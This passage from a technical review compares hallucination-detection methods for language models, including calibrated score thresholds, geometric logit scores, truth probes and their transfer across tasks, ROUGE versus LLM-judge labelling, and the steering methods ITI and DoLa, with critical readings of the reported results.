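| Lexical similarity | 40–73 | 30–57 |
| All four combined | 57–71 | 82–91 |

Li and colleagues recommend the combination for its robustness, and it avoids the failures of lexical similarity. But the spectral eigenvalue score alone had a better worst case on both datasets, and its averages were only 1.0 and 0.4 points lower. It also beat the combination on two sets of mathematics problems. With 5,000 calibration questions instead of 1,000, the combination's average lead on CoQA grew to about 3.5 points. The main reason to combine scores is that a developer may not know in advance which will work best.

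The method is mathematically guaranteed to keep the false alarm rate below α, given enough calibration questions. In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues adjusted the limits to reach the 10% rate. The guarantee also assumes that new questions the model answers well produce scores like those in the calibration set. If right answers vary more in a new subject and a quarter of them exceed the old limits, the false alarm rate becomes 25%.

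Mixing TriviaQA and CoQA questions in one calibration set of 3,000 improved detection slightly in most cases. The experiment doesn't test the guarantee on new data, because the mixture included questions from both test datasets.

### A geometric score for each token

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a classifier that chooses the next token from its vocabulary. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs must label a horse as one or the other, and the paper compares this mistake to a hallucination.

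The model's last layer gives each token v a score, or logit, equal to w_v·z + b_v. Here z is the vector for the text so far, and w_v and b_v are learned weights. Liu and colleagues adapt two measures that they call NCI and fDBD. With ĉ as the highest-scoring token and μ as an estimate of the average training vector, NCI measures how closely z points towards that token's weights:

NCI = w_ĉ · (z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖

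fDBD measures how far z would have to move before another token c overtook ĉ:

D(c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c) · z + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

It divides this distance by ‖z − μ‖ and averages the result over the k strongest competitors. Both measures then average over all tokens in the answer. A low value suggests a hallucination.

The table gives AUROC for two small models on common-sense questions (CSQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy used three sampled answers per question.

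| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, CSQA | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, CSQA | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.602 | 0.762 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.591 | 0.668 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.772 |

The new measures add only about 2% to the running time, and fDBD was the best method in all four columns. It also beat simple confidence scores on a model with 32 billion parameters. The absolute scores are still modest. A detector with an AUROC of 0.692 rates a right answer as more suspicious than a wrong one in about three comparisons out of ten.

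The comparison with semantic entropy is probably unfair. With only three samples, a version of semantic entropy that counts answers can take only three values: 0, 0.64 and 1.10 nats. Li and colleagues tested the same Llama model on GSM8K, but drew 20 samples and compared only the final numbers. Their AUROC for semantic entropy was 0.83, against 0.644 here. Part of that gap may come from a different rule for labelling questions. Part may also come from comparing only final numbers, since two valid solutions can share a final number but hardly any wording.

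Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often a few tokens long. They describe their approach as robust to distribution shift because it needs no trained classifier. But a user still has to choose a threshold, and AUROC can't show whether a threshold chosen on mathematics problems would work on legal questions.

### Unfamiliar input or an uncertain model

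Although NCI and fDBD come from OOD detection, their formulas don't support reading a poor score as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The only term that refers explicitly to the training data is μ, and Liu and colleagues had no practical way to calculate it for a language model because the training set is so large. They replaced it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as close to equal as possible.

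For the Llama model, whose last layer has no bias terms, this point is zero, so NCI reduces to the winning token's logit divided by the length of z. NCI worked better without a sample of familiar questions for comparison. When Liu and colleagues instead estimated μ from CSQA's training questions, the AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below that of perplexity.

The method by Li and colleagues takes its statistical test from OOD detection, but it doesn't measure familiarity either. Its four scores all measure disagreement between answers, and its calibration set contains questions the model answers well, not examples of the model's training data.

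Liu and colleagues write that OOD detection and hallucination detection both "boil down to measuring the model's uncertainty". That describes their own scores well, but Ren and colleagues found it useful to measure unfamiliarity separately. Either can also occur without the other. For example, the sum 48,213 + 17,906 may appear nowhere in the training data, yet a model can be certain of the answer and right. A model can also be certain of a popular misconception, which is familiar but wrong.

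The analogy with classifiers is also limited because a language model can express the right answer to almost any question, even an unfamiliar one, and may be able to work it out. A classifier with no label for horses can only give a wrong answer when shown one.

The success of these detectors is therefore good evidence that uncertainty accompanies many errors, but not that distribution shift causes them. To test whether it does, researchers would need to measure how far each answer in a large set of right and wrong answers is from the training data, as in Ren's method. They could then check whether distance predicts errors among answers with the same level of uncertainty.

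### Probes on new tasks

Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task worked on another only when both tasks required similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, it was no better than scores based on the model's output probabilities, which need no training. They conclude that models have several internal signals of truth and advise caution in using trained detectors in practice.

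*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports this by comparing the probes' weight vectors. Transfer succeeded only between probes whose vectors pointed in similar directions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. That term is too strong. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to zero. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.4 would have a good deal in common, though perhaps not enough for a reliable detector.

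*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. Probes for five types of true and false statement also worked well on one another's data, but failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods. A probe trained on one dataset of lies had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. This is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, and means the probe usually rated true statements as more suspicious than false ones.

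Training a single probe on all the domains together restored high scores on all of them. So a common signal exists, and broad training data can help a probe find it. This is a practical remedy for a company that knows which subjects its users will ask about. It is weaker evidence about performance on new data, because the probe had trained on every domain in the test. Leaving one domain out of training and testing on it would be more informative.

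Probes transfer better between models than between tasks. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model's text usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 of their normal result on text from other models. This matters for using an open model to check a commercial one. It suggests that these probes respond mainly to properties of the text, such as an implausible name, rather than to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

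TruthV, the method in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), detects hallucinations without any training. It uses activation patterns in the feed-forward blocks, where models seem to store many facts. It had the best average accuracy among training-free methods on HaluEval, a benchmark covering question answering, dialogue and summarising.

Detectors that need no training can still depend on the data used to set them up. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) cites ReDeEP, an unsupervised detector that needs different settings for different datasets. The paper recommends tuning every detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with simple classifiers. Any claim that a detector works on new data should rest on at least these checks.

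### Detectors that had learned to measure length

A detector's score is only as reliable as the labels that mark which answers are wrong. Many studies label an answer as hallucinated when its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a short reference answer, is below a fixed threshold. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested how far the apparent success of detectors depended on this labeling method. They labeled the same answers twice, once with ROUGE and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

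The table gives average AUROC over three sets of questions. Eigenscore measures how much the internal activations vary between sampled answers, and eRank estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B: ROUGE labels | Llama-3.1-8B: judge's labels | Mistral-7B: ROUGE labels | Mistral-7B: judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
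| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on one set of questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31.5% drop, but Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide by the lower figure. They also conclude that performance fell steeply across all methods, but with Llama, perplexity and semantic entropy improved slightly on average. The change in ranking is more important. Eigenscore beats semantic entropy on both models with ROUGE labels but loses to it on both with the judge's labels.

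Answer length explains much of this. A long answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference, and answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the ROUGE threshold, even when they were right. Eigenscore and eRank both correlate strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89), so their scores agreed with the faulty labels. Repeating an answer's content four times raised one AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

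Answers that the judge marked wrong also tended to be longer, so length helps to identify them. When the prompts included worked examples, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. But a detector based on length would work poorly on new data, because a domain that needs long explanations would trigger constant false alarms. Janiak and colleagues saw the same link between length and hallucination in HaluEval, so detectors that do well there, including TruthV, need to be compared with a detector that uses only length.

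These findings also cast doubt on the high scores that Li and colleagues report, because they used ROUGE labels too. They counted a question as safe only if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers passed. A model that was right 17 times out of 20 would count as hallucinating, so the label partly measures disagreement between samples, which the detectors also measure. This may be one reason semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 on TriviaQA in their study, compared with 0.73 to 0.77 in Janiak and colleagues' study with ROUGE labels.

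A language model is a better source of labels only if its instructions are right. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared seven judges' labels with human labels for 900 answers. Under one prompt, the judges had to check whether the reference supported the answer, and under another, whether the answer was factually correct.

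With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers, often because they contained true details that the short reference lacked. With the second, it flagged 40. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 0.02 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. The two prompts differ in whether they test faithfulness to the reference or factuality, and a more capable judge does not reliably tell these apart.

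Valjakka and colleagues found that the ROUGE thresholds that best matched human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. Even at those thresholds, ROUGE agreed only moderately with the human labels. Janiak and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it agreed with them far better than ROUGE did. However, the check covered only 200 answers from one model and one dataset. They also counted refusals as hallucinations, which rewards a detector for flagging "I don't know". The direction of their result is convincing, but the size of each drop depends on the judge.

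### Steering a model with the same signals

If a model's activations show that an answer is going wrong, developers could try to change those activations before the model finishes writing. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) found in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* that hidden states in LLaMA models differed between genuine and fabricated answers, and they saw great potential in using this difference to reduce hallucination. Researchers had already tried to do so with two methods in 2023.

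Inference-time intervention (ITI) first trains probes on the model's attention heads and selects the heads whose activations best separate true from false answers. While the model writes, ITI then shifts each selected activation h in the direction θ associated with truth:

h′ = h + α · σ · θ

Here σ is the usual spread of activations in that direction, and α sets the strength of the push.

DoLa needs no labelled answers. It relies on the idea that factual knowledge affects a model's predictions mainly in the later layers. For each plausible next token v, it compares the final layer's prediction with that of an earlier layer:

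score(v) = log p_final(v) − log p_early(v)

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is". An early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.20, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would favour "Sydney". DoLa would choose "Canberra" because its probability doubled between the layers, while that of "Sydney" hardly changed.

ITI and DoLa were both tested on TruthfulQA, among other benchmarks, with LLaMA models that are now several generations old. Gains there are weak evidence that the methods would help current models, which have largely saturated TruthfulQA. ITI also shares a weakness with the probes it relies on. If the direction that separates true from false answers differs between tasks, shifting activations along a direction learned from questions about misconceptions may not improve the answer to a legal question,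 and may make it worse. DoLa avoids that problem, but it fails whenever the later layers strengthen a false answer, as they might for a misconception the model has learned well.

Steering can also change more than developers intend, as it did in Shapira and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy. Developers using ITI or a similar method should therefore choose α on one dataset and measure accuracy on others, including on questions the model already answers correctly.
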